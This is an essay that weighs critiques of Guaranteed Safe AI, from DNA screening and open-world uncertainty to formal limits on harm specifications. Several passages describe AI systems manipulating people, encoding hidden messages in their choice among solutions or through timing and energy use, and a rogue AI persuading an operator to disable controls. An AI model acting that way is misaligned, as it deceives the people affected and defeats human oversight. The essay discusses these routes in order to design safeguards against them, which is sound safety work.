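Crowds can be easier to model than individuals. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann considers Guaranteed Safe AI less suitable where safety depends on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers averages them out. If each of a million households independently has a 5% chance of running a kettle at a given moment, the total will almost always be between about 49,000 and 51,000. On a street of 20 households, the average is one kettle, but three or more will be running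 about one time in 13.

The averaging fails when people act together. At half-time in a football final, several hundred thousand households might switch on their kettles at once. An AI that sent every household the same advice could have a similar effect, so a model of the crowd also has to include the AI's messages to people.

### Can a model allow for manipulation?

Ammann wants the approach to cover AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they can model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on the post asked for a sketch of a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or of a specification that would stop an AI from exploiting it. The commenter strongly expected the approach to fail here, unless it meant not building such systems or using them only for tasks with a provably correct and unique answer. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work such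 tasks make up.

The idea of a unique answer comes from Ammann's defence against hidden messages. An AI that can choose among many acceptable solutions can encode a message in its choice. If a proof shows that only one solution is acceptable, the AI can either give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Ammann would also accept a looser rule that limits how many bits the choice can carry.

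If the battery fans had four speeds, there would be about a million possible ten-minute plans. If all of them were safe, each choice could carry 20 bits, or 2,880 bits over a day, enough for 360 characters of ordinary text. If the gatekeeper accepted only the cheapest safe plan, with a fixed rule for ties, the daily total would fall to 144 bits.

Another commenter used this to sketch an answer to the challenge. The designers would assume that messages of fewer than N bits are psychologically safe for people, and limit how often people can use the AI accordingly. The proposal has the right form for an overapproximation, since it doesn't predict what anyone will do. But the commenter acknowledged that nobody knows a good value for N, and that a thousand bits in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand in a year. The AI might also leak information through its response time or energy use.

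Length is also a poor measure of what a message can do. One bit is enough to answer "Should we evacuate the building?" Proving the answer correct would prevent a false alarm, but the proof would need a model of the fire, and limiting the number of bits would help little.

Ordinary conversation far exceeds any such limit, since a reply of 1,000 characters can carry thousands of bits. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise note that whether advice is harmful can depend on all sorts of facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Forbidding advice that the AI believes to be harmful would avoid that need, but would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs.

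Andrew Dickson gives misinformation as another example. A developer can't know whether someone will post a chatbot's reply online, use it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context.

### Does a proof about DNA need a simulated body?

Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

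Ammann agrees that a precise prediction, such as how many times an infected person will cough, would need an impossible amount of measurement and computation. But a safety proof only has to rule out infection. Ammann suggests checking every protein that a virus can make against every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. The proof treats any virus that might get in as dangerous, so it doesn't have to consider what happens afterwards.

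This answers Dickson's claim, provided that the check never misses a dangerous pair and that only pairs matter. But "cannot enter a human cell" is a narrower guarantee than "harmless", because a sequence could also harm people by producing a poison or damaging crops. The DNA-screening example from Dalrymple and colleagues covers toxic chemicals and other harmful substances as well as pathogens. Each further route to harm needs its own model, and the proof does not cover routes that nobody has listed.

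The check would also forbid useful things. Ammann acknowledges that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies, and that a test for binding to human cells would flag many valuable drugs. Simple errors could make it stricter still. Suppose a harmless virus has 10 proteins and there are 2,000 on the surface of human cells, which makes 20,000 pairs. If the program wrongly flags one harmless pair in 10,000, and these errors are independent, it will reject about 86% of harmless viruses. To reject only 1%, it would have to be wrong about fewer than one pair in two million. (The figures are invented.)

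Ammann suggests recovering some of the useful sequences by designing an antibody against each potentially dangerous protein and refusing to make a protein only if no antibody works against it. Monitoring systems would watch for the threats, and clinics would produce the antibodies when needed. Ammann says this is beyond current capabilities. The scheme would also change what has to be proved, because safety would depend on whether the monitoring works in time, clinics have supplies and people accept treatment. All of these are harder to model than the contact between two proteins.

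Omohundro avoids modelling the biology by having the synthesis machine refuse any sequence that a safety board hasn't approved. In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro says that the proposal was never for an automatic system to decide which sequences are safe. Yet the 2024 paper, which Omohundro co-wrote, describes an AI that would use a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify whether a sequence's risk stays below a set limit.

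The same paper also suggests machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine would still make any dangerous sequence that nobody had put on its list, whereas Omohundro's machine would not. But Omohundro's machine also would not make harmless sequences the board hasn't considered. A sequence of only 100 letters has about 10^60 possible versions, so researchers who design new ones would always have to wait for the board to review them.

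### A flaw in someone else's server

In the 2024 debate over formal verification, a commenter who generally supports proofs about code gave an example that involves only software. A program sends a series of innocent requests over the internet, which happen to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server. The commenter asked how anyone could write a specification that rules this out, let alone prove that the program meets it.

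Proving that the program works as intended doesn't show that it won't harm the server. Engineers can prove that it works from its own code, whatever inputs arrive, but whether it harms the server depends on code they don't have. The commenter added that this should be the easy case, because software behaves exactly and people can in principle know it down to the last bit. Biology is much less clear-cut.

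The battery controller would have this problem if it fetched electricity prices from a market's server. Without any information about that server, a sound model must allow it to do anything after any message, including crashing and disrupting the market. If the specification forbids that, the bound on the chance of a violation is 100% from the first request. Testing couldn't rule out a disruption, because with ten kinds of request there are 10^20 possible series of 20 requests, and trying a million series a second would take about three million years.

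The operator could restrict the specification to fires in the building, but the server would still be at risk and the proof would not cover it. A one-way link that delivers prices without letting the controller send anything would remove this route to harm.

Proponents also want to make the server itself secure. Ammann hopes AI will help people replace critical software with versions proved free of bugs, and Omohundro said in the debate that the aim was to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. If a proof shows that a server withstands every series of requests, the controller's proof no longer has to consider what those requests might do to it. But the guarantee won't cover the old server in the commenter's example until someone replaces it.

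### Knowing how much is missing

In a comment that Ammann quotes, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich makes the general objection that safety "in an open world cannot be proved". He argues that a proof would require perfectly quantifying epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge rather than chance, and that this is impossible. In an open world, things can happen that the model doesn't include.

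At the battery store, the half-speed proof allows 0.5% for fan breakdowns. Let u be the chance of overheating from causes that the model leaves out. The total risk is then at most 0.5% + u, so the operator's 1% limit is guaranteed only if u is at most 0.5%. Someone has to justify that bound on u, even though it must cover causes that nobody has thought of.

The operator needs only an upper limit on u, not perfect knowledge of it. If 600 independent ten-minute periods pass without a surprise, the operator can set that limit at 0.5% with 95% confidence, as long as future periods are like those 600. In an open world, there may be no good reason to expect that they will be. A new battery supplier, for example, could suddenly change u. Dietterich asks for more precision than a proof needs, but he is right that past data alone can't provide the limit.

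Ammann mostly replies by narrowing the problem. The specification names particular states that a particular system must not enter, and a backup controller only has to be able to bring the system back. This works when the modeller can list the ways into a forbidden state, or block them physically. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) supports Dietterich's concern about open worlds, concluding that no training process will cover every situation a robot may meet. It recommends that developers design for safety from the beginning rather than give up on it.

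### Three replies about complexity

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world may be too complex to model. One is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. Credal sets and missing probabilities make this possible. But someone still has to say how large the uncertainty is, which is the difficulty Dietterich raises, and the resulting bound has to be low enough to use. For the unknown server, an honest account of the uncertainty gives a bound of 100%, so including uncertainty in a model doesn't ensure a useful guarantee.

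The next reply is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This assumes that reliable success requires accurate prediction, but a system can also succeed by responding to feedback. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting the weather, because it turns the heating on or off as the room's temperature changes. An AI trying to persuade someone could similarly adjust its arguments as the person reacted.

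An AI can also succeed through repeated attempts. If a plan has a 5% chance of success, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 100 independent attempts is 99.4%. Some harms need no plan, as the server example shows. The reply is a good objection, however, to anyone who believes both that an AI could foresee the effects of its actions in detail and that no such model could exist.

The last reply, that every safety strategy relies on assumptions, is true, but some strategies need far fewer than others. Keeping an AI off the internet requires assumptions about cables and radio signals, while safely letting it send arbitrary requests requires assumptions about every server it can reach. Testing and better training can also reduce a risk without establishing an upper limit on it, so they are worth doing where nobody can give a guarantee.

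### Are there theoretical limits?

Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, has tried to prove that some of these difficulties are unavoidable. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can be complete if what counts as harm depends on something outside the specification. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025) puts the result as an inequality:

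I(O; I) < H(O).

H(O) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an outcome is actually harmful. I(O; I) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. If half of all outcomes are harmful, H(O) is one bit. A specification that always gave the right verdict would remove the whole bit, but according to the theorem, no specification can do this.

Young's argument depends mostly on the premise that harm is external. Young also cites the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about its source, but the inequality allows for cases where no information is lost. Someone who thinks a specification could capture harm completely in some narrow setting would reject the premise.

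A safety proof can also work with an incomplete specification. Suppose half of all outcomes are harmful. An "accurate" rule correctly classifies 90% of harmful outcomes and 90% of harmless ones, while a "cautious" rule rejects every harmful outcome and half of the harmless ones. The accurate rule removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty about whether an outcome is harmful, and the cautious rule removes only 0.31. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of alignment. The accurate rule scores higher on that measure, even though it accepts a tenth of the harmful outcomes and the cautious rule accepts none.

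However, someone has to define harm before anyone can claim that a rule rejects every harmful outcome. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a formal definition, but the modeller has to choose whose preferences to use. Whether a parent harms a child by refusing it ice cream may depend on whether the modeller uses the parent's preferences or the child's.

Young's other result, in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025), is about computing time. Young considers an AI whose rules contain ambiguous terms. Each term has two meanings, and some meanings conflict. For example, "privacy" might mean not recording conversations, while one meaning of "helpful" requires a record. Three such terms have eight combinations of meanings, and 30 have about a billion. Young proves that deciding whether any combination avoids all the conflicts is NP-complete, so no known method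 is efficient in every case.

This limit applies to the hardest cases, and to an AI that checks its own understanding of its rules. A gatekeeper instead uses a specification whose meaning people have already fixed in formal language. NP-completeness is also compatible with the gatekeeper's division of labour, because a program can quickly check a combination once an AI has found it. Nor does NP-completeness establish Young's further claim that an AI that answers quickly can't have checked its rules completely, which Young infers from the exponential time such problems typically take at worst. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* reports that deciding whether harm occurred is also intractable in general, but that the models should be small enough for a program to try every possibility.

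Young recommends adding physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that don't depend on its software. A circuit breaker, for example, trips at a certain current whatever the software does, but no comparable device exists for an AI's words. At the battery store, the backup that relies only on stopping the charger could be a hardware cut-out like the breaker. If it tripped whenever any cell reached 46 degrees, no cell would pass 48.4, regardless of what the AI or the staff did with the fans. The proof would still have to assume that nobody disables the cut-out.

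### Which domains are suitable?

The examples in the 2024 paper include household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate. Ammann's later account is narrower. Its exclusion of chaotic dynamics makes the climate a doubtful case, and household robots have to deal with exactly the kind of individual behaviour that doesn't average out. Proponents and critics now agree about some domains, though they expect different kinds of guarantee:

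| Domain | Ammann and Omohundro | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Software | AI could help replace critical code with verified versions | Dickson accepts proofs about code, but not about what happens to the machine that runs it |
| Aircraft and vehicles | Ammann sees current or near-future uses in aviation, railways and self-driving cars | Dickson expects fewer accidents, but no proof that a car or drone won't crash |
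| Power grids and supply chains | Ammann considers management and control problems a good fit | Dickson supports verifying the software in power plants, but not claims about physical outcomes |
| DNA synthesis | Omohundro proposes an approved list, and Ammann a limit on cell entry | Dickson doesn't expect provably safe machines |
| Chatbots | Ammann considers them unsuitable | Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds agree |

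Dickson's example of a good use of formal tools is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used one to check the landing computer's design for errors. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the tool did not address the other 80%. Proponents of provably safe AI want to extend proofs to those other risks.

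Power grids are a promising candidate for formal world models because engineers understand the physics, they can measure the equipment, and demand from millions of customers mostly averages out. Supply chains depend more on people's reactions. If an AI announces that a medicine may run short, pharmacies may order extra and cause the shortage. The model would have to include that reaction, or the specification would have to control who sees the forecast.

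Zac Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains to argue that the work is feasible, but to the need for guarantees about current and near-future AI to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that protecting infrastructure would limit the damage that a rogue AI or a malicious person could do. This is a good reason to verify a power grid's controls, even if nobody can model the people who run it. But verified controls offer much less protection against an AI that persuades one of those people to switch them off.
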